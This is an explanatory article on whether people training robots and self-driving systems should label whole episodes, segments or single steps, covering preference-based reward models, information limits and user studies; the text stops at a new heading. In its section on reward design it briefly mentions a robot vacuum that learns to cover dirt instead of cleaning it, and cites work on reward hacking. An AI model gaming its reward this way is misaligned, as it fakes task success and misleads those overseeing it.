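# Judging whole episodes or single steps: human feedback for training robots and self-driving systems

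## The claim, its source and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A robot, or the software that drives a car, tries something, receives a number that measures how good the result was, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. In the standard version, this number, called the reward, follows every action. In a video game, the reward can come from the score. Tasks in a laundry room or on a city street have no built-in score, so a person often has to judge the behaviour. Someone must then decide whether that person should judge each moment, a short stretch, or the whole attempt.

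In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) write that in self-driving and robotics it is easier to say whether a complete run was "good" or "bad" than to provide a reward at each step. Their example is a robot folding a pile of clothes. It is not clear what reward would guide the robot while it works, but it is easy to see afterwards whether the clothes are folded.

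They assume this without testing it. The paper is theoretical and proves that an algorithm can learn from one such label per attempt under certain conditions. Its only experiment uses a simulated grid of 10 by 15 points, where a program, rather than a person, labels each attempt 1 if the learner spends the last three of its thirty moves at or next to a goal, and 0 otherwise.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, had already made much the same argument about cars. They say that scoring every situation and action of a drive is a "Sisyphean" task, which a person might refuse or take too long over. They don't test this either. They would instead ask for a score for the whole drive that equals the sum of all the rewards along it. Adding up thousands of moments is harder than saying whether a drive was good, so the ease of the simpler judgment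 doesn't show that people could easily give this score.

The clothes example also favours the claim, which could well hold for folding laundry but not for driving. A judge can glance at the folded pile at the end and see nearly everything they need to know. But a car can arrive on time and undamaged after pulling dangerously in front of a cyclist, so whoever labels that drive has to have watched it.

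### The terms, on one shirt

Suppose a robot with two arms takes a minute to fold a shirt and decides ten times a second what to do next. Each decision is a step, in which the robot observes its situation through cameras and joint sensors, and then acts. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, now usually a neural network. An episode is one complete attempt, from the crumpled shirt to the moment the robot stops, so it has 600 steps here. The trajectory is the ordered record of every situation and action in the episode. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the field, notes that people often call trajectories episodes. A segment is a continuous part of the trajectory, such as the two seconds, or 20 steps, in which the robot folds the left sleeve.

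A per-step reward is a number for a single step. Let the robot get 1 at the step that completes a clean fold, −2 at a step that drops the shirt, and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of these over the episode,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} r_t,$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. Four clean folds and one drop give a return of 2. A segment that contains the drop and one of the folds has a partial return of −1. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that a shirt folded sooner counts for more.

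Value and advantage both depend on future rewards. The value of a situation is the return expected from then on under the current policy. Suppose the robot now gets a single reward of 1 at the end if the shirt is folded, and nothing before. If it succeeds 8 times out of 10 once both sleeves are in and the shirt lies flat, that situation has a value of 0.8. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. Suppose the policy grips the hem five times in six and then succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise grips the collar and succeeds 30% of the time, which averages to the same 0.8. The hem grip then has an advantage of +0.1 and the collar grip has one of −0.5. A stricter version, the optimal advantage, compares an action with the best one available and assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards, so it is never above zero.

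A single verdict on a whole attempt also makes it hard to work out which steps caused a good or bad result, a problem called credit assignment. If a robot takes a shirt sleeve a little too high at second 12 and the shirt comes out crooked at second 60, the verdict "crooked" does not show which step caused it. Efroni and colleagues observe that the rewards for individual steps generally cannot be recovered from their total, although the total can be calculated from them. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which concerns software agents that operate phone screens, describes the same problem with a single reward per trajectory and adds a second signal, in which a language model marks every action as necessary, useless or harmful. If people did this marking, it would bring back the labour that whole-attempt labels were supposed to save.

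Feedback granularity is how much behaviour one human judgment covers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides it into episodes, segments and steps. An episode label is one judgment of a whole episode. It can be a verdict of success or failure, a rating, or a preference for one episode over another. The survey also mentions an intermediate arrangement in which people judge single steps but receive the questions in batches from the same episode, because the context makes answering easier. A person may therefore see more of an episode than each answer covers.

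### How comparisons become rewards

A robot may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone will watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, addressed this with a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict rewards from a limited number of human judgments and then supplies rewards in the person's place. Their system ran three processes at once. The first trained the policy to maximise predicted reward. The second sent pairs of short clips from the policy's practice to a person, who said which was better. The third adjusted the reward model to fit all the answers so far. People judged less than 1% of what the system did.

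The person never states a number, so the method needs a bridge from "A is better than B" to rewards. It adds up the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip and takes the probability that the person prefers A to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_A}}{e^{\sum \hat r_A} + e^{\sum \hat r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum \hat r_A - \sum \hat r_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. For example, the predicted rewards might sum to 3 for clip A, where the sleeve goes over neatly, and to 1 for clip B, where it bunches up. The difference is 2, and $1/(1+e^{-2})$ is about 0.88, so the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings is converted in the same way into the chance that one beats the other.

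Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the choices people actually made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 when the person chooses A and 2.13 when the person chooses B. In the second case, training raises B's sum relative to A's. A tie counts half for each clip, and pairs the person cannot compare are left out of the data. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

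The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Sums of 10 and 8 give the same 0.88 as sums of 3 and 1, so comparisons between clips of equal length determine rewards only relative to one another. More important for granularity, the formula uses each clip's total, not how that total is spread across steps. Clip A's 3 may come from 0.15 on each of 20 steps, or from 3 on the step where the gripper catches the seam and 0 on the other 19. One comparison cannot distinguish these cases. Further comparisons can if they include the seam-catching step alongside different steps, but longer clips are likely to require more comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated preferences over full trajectories and accepts that this makes credit assignment harder.

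Good-or-bad labels can be modeled with the same mathematics. Chatterji and colleagues give each trajectory a hidden score and model the probability of a "good" label as the logistic function of that score, so a score of 2 means an 88% chance of "good". They regard such a label as weaker feedback than a preference because it doesn't compare the trajectory with another.

### From whole demonstrations to short clips

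Researchers were teaching robots by ranking their attempts before the reward models of 2017. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small robots, for which nobody could write down a reward or demonstrate the right behaviour. Their robot showed a complete run, an expert ranked it against earlier runs, and the robot estimated the expert's preferences and used the estimate to choose what to show next. In a simulated maze, with runs of 2,000 steps, it reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 for a version that consulted the expert directly about every candidate. The "expert" was a rule that favoured whichever run got closer to the target or reached it sooner. The paper ends by noting that an expert may be reacting to a fragment of the trajectory more than to the whole, which is the main objection to labelling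 whole episodes.

A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, cut the number of rankings to a couple of dozen on two test problems by choosing more carefully which run to show the expert. They describe preference learning as "allegedly less demanding" for the expert than the main alternative, inferring a reward from expert demonstrations. The word "allegedly" is fair, because they had not measured how demanding either method was.

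Short clips came into use at about the same time. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected that the earlier method needed long trajectories, and they showed their expert "snippets not whole solutions". These were pairs of runs from the same starting point, often only ten steps long. In a bicycle-balancing task they ran to 300 steps, still just a few seconds of riding. They reasoned that short demonstrations are intuitive and manageable for the expert to assess. The earlier group had used whole runs, also with the expert's comfort in mind, and in both studies the expert was a computer program.

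Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare clips of one to two seconds. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The clips generally began in different situations, which makes the judgments a little less clear, since a clip can look bad because the robot started in a bad position. Christiano's group estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, which used whole trajectories, in less than ten times the human time. The tasks differed too much for a controlled comparison, but the figures suggest that comparing short clips takes a person less than a tenth as long as comparing whole trajectories. Christiano's group also tested clip length and found short clips more helpful than single moments.

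Segments are still in common use. *SP3O* (2026) keeps the segment comparisons and drops the reward model, updating the policy from the preferences directly.

### Three claims in one

"It is easier to judge the whole episode" can mean that labeling episodes takes a person less effort. Readers may also take it to mean that the labels are more reliable, or that they are enough for a robot to learn from. Reliable labels are ones that the same person would repeat, that other people would agree with, and that match what people actually want. Each of the three readings can be true while the others are false. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and arrived at seven separate measures of feedback quality. Some concern a person's ability to express a judgment, and some concern the machine's ability to learn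 from it.

If a robot that has just started learning to handle shirts fails 500 times in a row, labelling every episode a failure is easy and accurate, but the identical labels give the robot no reason to prefer one attempt to another. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes training that leaves out tasks every model fails or every model solves, because neither kind gives the learner a useful signal. A tired supervisor who wrote "the sleeve was better that time" on a few of the robot's attempts would work harder and make more mistakes, but might teach it more.

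The evidence on reliability points both ways. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected running feedback from 50 people while they watched agents play three simple games. Within a single game, people gave very different scores to stretches of play that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 steps apart. That counts against moment-by-moment scoring, at least when people do it live, though some viewers may have been responding sensibly to what had happened in between. It also doesn't show that the same people would have scored whole games more consistently. *PAWS* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that people's preferences are hard to elicit reliably over long trajectories, so it uses short segments of fixed length. That premise is also an assumption, about as well supported as the one about folding clothes.

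Even effort depends on what one counts. Watching two complete shirt-folding episodes to compare them takes two minutes and produces one answer. In the same two minutes, a person working at the pace of Christiano's contractors, four seconds per comparison, could compare 30 pairs of short clips. Comparing the full episodes is less work than scoring each of 1,200 steps, and it takes only seconds if a look at the two finished shirts is enough. But someone with an afternoon to train a robot needs to know how much the robot learns per hour of their time, which the effort per label doesn't measure.

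## What a per-step reward asks of a person

"Providing a reward at each step" can mean two jobs. An engineer can write a formula in advance that computes a reward for anything the robot might do, or a person can watch what the robot did and score each step. Chatterji and colleagues don't distinguish the two. Their general claim contrasts evaluating a run with rewarding each step, which sounds like scoring, but their laundry example is about how hard it is to design a useful reward, which is the engineer's job.

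Writing a reward formula is hard. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four difficulties. First, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may learn to cover the dirt up. Second, the formula has to guide the robot towards the goal without replacing the goal. Third, some events, such as a patient's death in a medical application, call for an infinitely negative reward, which standard algorithms can't handle, so the engineer picks an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when several aims compete, someone has to decide the trade-off between them beforehand. A person who watches the robot avoids much of this, because they only have to recognise covered-up dirt when they see it. So evidence that engineers write faulty reward formulas for driving doesn't show that a passenger would struggle to score a drive.

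Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* that it is often easier to evaluate whether a robot has folded the clothes than to "assign a reliable reward to every individual action". Five things could make this true, though not all of them favour judging the whole episode: the number of labels, the later consequences of each action, competing criteria, how short each step is, and doubt about what the score refers to.

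### The number of labels

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot arm trained to lift and stack objects. The arm acted 10 times a second in 20-second episodes, so a person scoring every step would have to give 200 numbers per episode instead of one. At four seconds an answer, roughly the pace of Christiano's contractors when they compared clips, that would take more than 13 minutes.

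Yet Cabi's annotators did label every step. They moved a cursor through the video and drew a curve showing how far the task had progressed, which gave hundreds of labelled frames a minute. At that rate, a 20-second episode with 200 steps takes about a minute at most. The annotator only decides where the curve should rise, level off or fall, and the software reads the value for each step from the curve. Some tasks need even less work. In the simulated tasks in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020), the reward is 0 until the arm has solved the task and 1 afterwards, so one mark at the moment of success could label all the steps in an episode, of which there are up to 400. The paper still calls step labels laborious and episode labels "usually easier to obtain".

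Scoring a robot's progress by elapsed time saves annotators effort but doesn't work well. *SARM* (2025), which describes a reward model for long robot tasks, gives the example of folding a T-shirt. Flattening the shirt takes longer on some attempts than on others, so the same fully flattened shirt can get any score from 0.2 to 0.8. The method uses annotations of the subtasks instead, which still take far less work than judging every frame separately.

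The number of steps to label also depends more on the robot's controller than on anything the person sees. If the same arm made 30 decisions a second, the 20 seconds would contain 600 steps but be no harder to watch. If the number of labels is the main obstacle, people who can draw a curve or mark a few boundaries instead should find step labels only a little more work than episode labels. If they still struggle, there must be another cause.

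### Consequences that come later

In Cabi's stacking task, the arm has to grasp the first object so that it can set it down safely on the second. A grasp that looks firm at second 3 can make the stack impossible at second 15. Wirth's group consider single actions demanding to judge mainly because the expert has to know how things will probably turn out in the long run. They consider judging situations slightly less demanding, and whole trajectories "arguably the least demanding", because the expert can look at the outcome. They cite no measurement of effort for that last claim.

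Strictly, a per-step reward requires no foresight. The robot that folds shirts gets 0 for gripping the hem and 1 when the fold is complete, and the learning algorithm works out how much credit the grip deserves. But people don't score this way. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on correcting robot arms interactively, observes that a human teacher's score for an action already takes its long-term consequences into account, unlike a standard reward. Wirth's group report, from earlier work on advice to learning systems, that feedback about immediate reward is hard to use and that feedback about the long-term result is preferable. So the rater estimates something closer to a value or an advantage, which requires a forecast.

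With a recording, the rater doesn't have to predict how the episode will end, because they can watch the ending before scoring the grip. But each recording shows only one outcome, so a collar grip that succeeds 30% of the time will look like a good choice in about three recordings out of ten. If step scores are hard to give because they depend on later consequences, raters who have seen the ending should agree more about early steps than raters who score live, especially in tasks like stacking, where early mistakes show up late. That would be a reason to show raters whole episodes, though not necessarily to ask for only one judgment per episode.

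### Several criteria on one scale

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) say in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that evaluating each action of a self-driving car is burdensome because the judge has to consider safety, comfort and speed. Braking hard for a ball that rolls into the road, for example, is safe but uncomfortable and slow, and the judge has to combine all three in a single number.

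This doesn't clearly favour rating the whole drive. On a clear road, the criteria don't conflict during most steps. Over half an hour they almost certainly will, and the rater then has to weigh one hard stop and one impatient overtake against ten minutes saved. An episode label requires only one such judgment, but it is harder than judging a single step.

People also have trouble keeping their numbers consistent. Cabi's annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but often disagreed on the scale of their curves. One might put a good grasp at 0.3 and a finished lift at 0.7 where another put them at 0.5 and 0.9. Cabi's group therefore trained the reward model on the order of frames within each episode and on which frames counted as success, and ignored the exact values. People who rate whole drives from 1 to 10 have the same trouble. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning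 from Human Feedback* attributes it to judging one thing with nothing to compare it to. If that is right, replacing scores with comparisons should make people more consistent whether they judge a step, a segment or an episode, and asking about safety and comfort separately should also help at every length.

### Steps too short to judge

A tenth of a second of video may show a gripper above a sleeve without showing whether it is approaching or leaving. Cabi's group say their curves would be hard to draw for tasks where speed matters, or for cyclic movements such as walking, which repeat the same poses. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) asks people to rate a robot's progress from 0 to 100, and shows them a trajectory instead of a single situation to make the ratings more reliable.

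Live scoring makes this worse. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite reaction times of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer pressed the button, the robot was 6 to 24 steps past the action they meant to score. Their algorithm credits the feedback to the step a fixed delay earlier and spreads some of it over the steps before that. The right delay varies with the task and the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) compares the six-step delay (0.2 seconds) that MacGlashan's group used with the one-step delay (just over a second) that suited its own task.

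All this is a good argument against judging isolated frames but a poor one for judging whole episodes, since two or three seconds are enough to see which way a gripper is moving. Du's group says that segments are easier to evaluate than steps or whole trajectories, because the annotator can concentrate on one manoeuvre, such as crossing an intersection or parking. They didn't test this, but it fits the argument better than the claim about episodes does. If the problem is that single frames are too short, judgments should get much easier as clips grow to a few seconds, and then stop getting easier. Showing the surrounding seconds while asking about one step should help about as much.

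### What the score refers to

Suppose the robot has dropped the shirt in a heap and then picks it up by the right corner. The action is excellent, the situation is poor and the task is perhaps 10% complete, so a rater who has to give one number could justify a high score or a low one. *FRESH* (2020), a method for training game-playing agents with human feedback, distinguishes feedback on an action, which is local and doesn't depend on how good the situation is, from feedback on a situation, which concerns the rewards still obtainable from it. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the feedback people give. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) sorts training methods by whether they treat a person's feedback as something like a reward or something like a value.

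MacGlashan's group found that people scored the same move differently depending on how the learner had behaved before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without walking on certain cells, and to score every move from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, the dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, took a needless detour, or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. Workers gave the same first move an average score of +9.8 if their dog had previously walked through the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

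These workers praised a badly behaved dog when it improved and scolded a well-behaved one when it got worse. That is close to what an advantage measures, so they weren't being careless. But a system that treats their numbers as rewards will learn that the same move is good at one time and bad at another. The experiment covers one move in a very simple world, so we can't infer much from it about the size of the effect in robotics. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also cites evidence that people's preferences between segments follow regret more closely than summed reward.

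People's standards can also shift when they label whole episodes. After 500 failures, a person might label a crooked but complete fold "good", but not a month later. Asking "is the shirt folded?" instead of "was that good?" removes most of the doubt, and a precise question about a step might do the same. If ambiguity explains the difficulty of judging steps, clearer instructions should reduce disagreement even when each label covers the same amount of behaviour. With vague instructions, people's standards should drift as the robot improves.

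### Checking an outcome and judging quality

Folding and driving, the two standard examples, differ here because a person labeling a folded shirt only has to check the outcome. This can save a lot of watching. Even human demonstrations need the check, since about 15% of those that Cabi's operators gave by remote control ended in failure.

Unless a drive ends in a crash, its final state doesn't show how good it was, so longer drives take more work to label. The final state may not be enough to judge folding either. *RARM* (2026), which tests a reward model on a two-armed robot, counts a fold as successful only if the shirt ends up within a target outline and the robot has completed three stages in order. A photograph taken at the end shows whether the shirt is within the outline, but not whether the robot completed the stages in order.

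Episode labels should therefore be quick and consistent for tasks such as folding, stacking or plugging in a cable. They should lose much of that advantage for driving, or for any task where the manner counts as much as the result. If a photograph is enough to judge the result, a program may be able to do the checking, and how easy the labeling is for a person matters less.

### Where whole-episode labels go wrong

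Long episodes are rarely good or bad throughout. A half-hour drive might contain 29 careful minutes and one dangerous merge, and two sensible raters could label it differently. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) avoids this disagreement with a rule that a stretch of behaviour is unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. The paper argues that leaving the decision to the rater's judgment produces less consistent labels.

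The rule works badly for long episodes. If the half-hour is divided into 60 stretches of 30 seconds, and a car drives each one safely 95% of the time, independently of the others, only $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%, of its drives count as safe. For a car that manages 90%, the figure is 0.2%. The second car makes twice as many mistakes, but both are rated "unsafe" nearly every time. The paper's method shows the rater the whole trajectory first and then asks about one segment at a time, using shorter segments when episodes are long and violations are rare. This takes more of the rater's time.

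A rater who answers at minute 30 also has to remember minute 4, and may be tired by then. Luck also misleads a rater who looks only at the result. With the two ways of gripping a shirt, luck averages out after a few dozen attempts because their success rates, 90% and 30%, are far apart. But if a reckless merge causes a crash one time in a thousand, a rater who checks only whether the car arrived will label the other 999 merges good.

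Finally, some mistakes are obvious as they happen. Anyone watching can see the robot drop the shirt at second 12, but a label for the whole episode, given at second 60, doesn't record when the mistake occurred. Letting people comment wherever they like can introduce a different bias, however. The survey of human feedback reports a concern that raters who mark progress within an episode may focus on short-term actions that are easy to judge and fail to convey what they want in the long term.

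### One bit per episode

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less when one answer is more likely than the other. If a fraction $p$ of episodes succeed, the average information per label is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A success-or-failure label for a whole attempt provides an average of 1 bit of information when half the attempts succeed, 0.47 bits when one in ten does, and 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. For a beginner robot that fails 500 times in a row, the average is close to zero.

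Du's group use the logistic model of good-or-bad labels to show how longer segments can have the same effect. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.05 per step. Over a 20-step segment the total is 1, and the chance of a "good" label is 73%. A slightly worse robot that earns 0.04 per step gets "good" 69% of the time, a difference that enough labels would reveal. Over 200 steps the totals are 10 and 8, and both robots get "good" more than 99.9% of the time. The model leaves out the possibility that a person raises their standards as the robot improves.

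A comparison also conveys at most one bit, and *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) points out that a person has to watch two trajectories to provide it. The paper instead collects a spoken-style correction to a single trajectory. "Farther from the stove" conveys more than a preference because the person could have said many other things. In the simplest geometric picture, according to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), each comparison halves the set of possible reward functions. Ten ideal comparisons would leave about a thousandth of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes grading whole episodes on several levels instead of two. Five grades raise the maximum to 2.3 bits.

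It would be too simple to conclude that people always buy ease with information. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate and asks whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the remaining possibilities neatly, and nobody can answer it. They measure what a question is worth as

$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H(q \mid \omega, Q).$$

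The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer $q$ to question $Q$. The second is the person's uncertainty, averaged over the preferences $\omega$ they might have. If the robot considers both answers equally likely and the person is guessing, the question is worth $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. If the person is instead 95% sure whichever way they lean, it is worth $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits. Two hundred guesses about steps of a tenth of a second could therefore teach a robot less than one confident verdict on the whole episode. Bıyık's group also subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, which makes the comparison fair. Step labels should be the better choice where people can give many confident ones per minute, and episode labels where they can't.

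A low ceiling does not rule out good results either. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay about language models, points out that training only on success or failure works very well in practice, even though many attempts fail for a silly reason such as one incorrect call to a tool. A program can check thousands of such attempts, so fractions of a bit add up, but they add up much more slowly when a person has to watch every drive.

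## User studies of how hard each kind of feedback is to give

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured how much effort people spend on judging a whole run and on picking out part of one. They recruited 144 people online and assigned half to a simulated lunar lander, which has to touch down upright between two flags, and half to captions for photographs. Each person in the lander group gave four kinds of feedback, five times each. They rated a video of one landing thumbs up or thumbs down, chose the better of two videos, marked the best part of one video by dragging the ends of a slider, and flew the lander themselves as a demonstration. The researchers varied the order so that practice and tiredness wouldn't favour any of the four.

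Marking the best part was the hardest. People said it took more mental effort than any of the other three, and they found it more frustrating, more needlessly complex and harder to use. It also took them the longest. Choosing between two landings took longer than giving a thumb and felt harder, and people were less sure of their answers. Some of the extra time is simply the second video, because the clock ran while people watched. The differences are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but that doesn't make them large. (For mental effort, the paper prints an overall test statistic of 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, which would mean no difference at all. It is probably the p-value in the wrong place, and the tests between pairs do show a difference.)

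A second measure of mental load gave a different result. While giving feedback, people had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, on the theory that a busy mind reacts more slowly. In the lander task, the only clear difference was that people reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the caption task, they reacted fastest while marking the part of the photograph that justified the caption, which they had called the hardest job. Koppol's group suggest that people spent longer on it and so had more chances to attend to the circle. Marking may also have annoyed people more than it taxed them.

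Giving one verdict on a whole run seems to take less effort than picking out a part of it. But nobody in this experiment scored every step, which is a different job from marking the best part. To mark the best part, a person has to search the video, and a video with 100 possible cut points contains 4,950 stretches to choose from. Someone scoring a given step doesn't have to search. Half of the landings were also failures, and a crash has no obvious best part. The lander suits episode labels unusually well because, as with a folded shirt, the last moments of the video show most of what a judge needs to know.

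The study measured workload, time, confidence and usability, but not accuracy. The researchers had made the landings themselves and knew which ones failed, so they could have checked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings against the actual outcomes. People were more confident when rating a landing this way than when comparing landings, but their ratings could still have been wrong.

People found flying the lander among the easiest kinds of feedback to give, even though four keys and 100 moments allow $4^{100}$ possible flights. Koppol's group had expected effort to rise with the number of possible answers. It may not have done so here because people never consider most of the options. This result weakens the argument that step labels must be hard because there are so many of them. People also didn't always prefer the easier kinds of feedback. The lander group ranked flying first, comparing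 second, the thumb third and marking last, even though comparing took longer and felt harder than the thumb.

Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) wrote in their survey, *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, that no existing work had directly studied how differences in effort between kinds of feedback affect what a machine learns. They also wanted a common measure of the burden of teaching, because time captures only part of it and people's reports of mental load vary enormously.

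### Asking about progress instead of quality

If step labels are hard because the question is vague, a clearer question should help. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* compares asking people at intervals during a run for a general quality score from 0 to 100 with asking them what percentage of the task is complete.

In the first of its three studies, two groups of 20 online workers watched a robot arm reach, pour and stir, and each worker gave 30 ratings. The progress group took 22 minutes and 3 seconds on average and the quality group 23 minutes and 10 seconds, or about 45 seconds per rating, including watching time. Both groups then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The researchers found no significant difference in time or in any of the questionnaire scores. They could have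 missed a modest difference with groups of 20, but the clearer question didn't make the job noticeably easier. Nobody gave a single label per run, so the study can't show whether ten ratings of a run are more tiring than one.

The clearer question did change the answers. In the second study, 36 other people, 18 for each question, watched five recordings of a robot making tea and rated each recording 15 or 20 times. The table gives the average score at the last step and the standard deviation between people's scores, averaged over the whole run. The paper doesn't give a standard deviation for the perfect run.

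| What happened in the run | Final quality score | Final progress | Spread, quality | Spread, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything went well | 95.1 | 91.5 | – | – |
| Robot dropped the cup onto the table but finished | 62.7 | 89.0 | 22.5 | 16.1 |
| Robot failed to pick up the stirrer and "stirred" without it | 23.1 | 61.3 | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Robot missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 82.0 | 94.1 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
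| Robot dropped the cup at the start and failed | 91.0 | 23.4 | 28.3 | 15.6 |

In the last row, the robot completed one of six subtasks, but the quality raters' final score was 91, nearly as high as for the perfect run. They had apparently gone back to scoring the latest movements, which were fine, while the progress raters still marked it down for the lost cup. A system that used the final quality score as an episode label would learn to treat this failure as a success.

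People differed less about progress in all four imperfect runs. The difference was clear for the failed run, fairly clear for the run where the robot dropped the cup onto the table, and just short of the usual threshold for significance for the two runs with the missing stirrer. Some of the agreement comes from the scale itself, because everyone knows that a successful task starts near 0 and ends near 100. But progress ratings can miss how well a task was done. The robot that dropped the cup onto the table got almost the same final progress rating as the one that placed it carefully. Similarly, a car could be rated "80% of the way there" whether it drove courteously or recklessly.

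The third study took place in the lobby of a university building, where 40 passers-by with no experience of robots used a game controller to make an arm add a topping to ice cream. Each then watched a replay of their own attempt and rated progress and quality at ten stops. The average spread was 11.6 points for progress and 25.5 for quality. Since everyone rated a different attempt, these figures mix differences in judgment with differences in what the arm did. A progress rating below 90 at the last stop identified every failed attempt, which is a useful check, although one question at the end would have done the same. The study leaves open whether a robot learns better from progress ratings than from other feedback.

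### Scoring while the robot acts

People have less time to think when they give feedback live. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches a learner act and presses one key for good and another for bad. The learner builds a model of which actions the trainer rewards and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Knox and Stone argue that this avoids most of the credit assignment problem, because the trainer responds shortly after the action and already takes its later consequences into account.

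Giving feedback on single actions by key press works best when trainers have time to respond. In Knox and Stone's version of Tetris, an action is the placement of a whole piece, and the learner takes less than one action per second, so it is clear which action each key press refers to. Nine trainers got their learners to clear an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm they tried reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games.

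Their other task was a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions. Knox and Stone therefore spread each key press over recent actions. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of a reaction delay of $x$ seconds, an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

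$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

For the car, the method treats every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If three actions began 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 seconds before the key press, the first two get 37.5% of the credit each and the third gets 25%. A later version, *Deep TAMER* (2017), credits behaviour from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the feedback. For the shirt-folding robot, which acts ten times a second, that covers 38 steps. So when people score a fast robot live, their feedback applies to a short segment rather than a single step, and the software estimates where that segment begins and ends.

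People also praise more than they criticise. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) found this in every condition of two Tetris experiments with university students. If a system adds up live feedback as though it were reward, too much praise can give a robot a higher total for working slowly. At an average of +0.1 per step, folding a shirt in 600 steps scores 60 and folding it in 1,200 steps scores 120. TAMER avoids this by considering only the feedback it expects for the next action. A generous judge may also label too many episodes as good, but a robot can't get more of those labels by taking longer over one shirt.

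Most of the trainers who taught TAMER to play Tetris in 2009 had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. They said they didn't think they could make it any better, which is different from being exhausted, and stopping may have been sensible. But TAMER learns nothing from silence because it can't distinguish a satisfied trainer from one who has stopped watching.

Knox and Glass's group tried to regain people's attention by making the learner play worse whenever they gave less feedback. Over all participants, this didn't significantly increase feedback. It may have helped among people who had trained their learners reasonably well, but the evidence is weak, with only one marginally significant comparison between groups of 10 and 16 people. The learners that were made to play badly at times also ended up playing worse than those that always played as well as they could. The wording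 of the instructions also affected how much feedback people gave. In the first experiment, the researchers told people to press a key if the learner had made a good or bad move. In the second, they said to do it "if you feel it is necessary", and people gave less feedback.

Training results varied widely. Late in the second experiment, 47 of 79 learners cleared more than 100 lines per game, and 23 cleared one line or none. Live feedback on single actions can teach a system quickly with one trainer and fail completely with another, even when trainers have enough time to judge every action.

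### One verdict or a comparison

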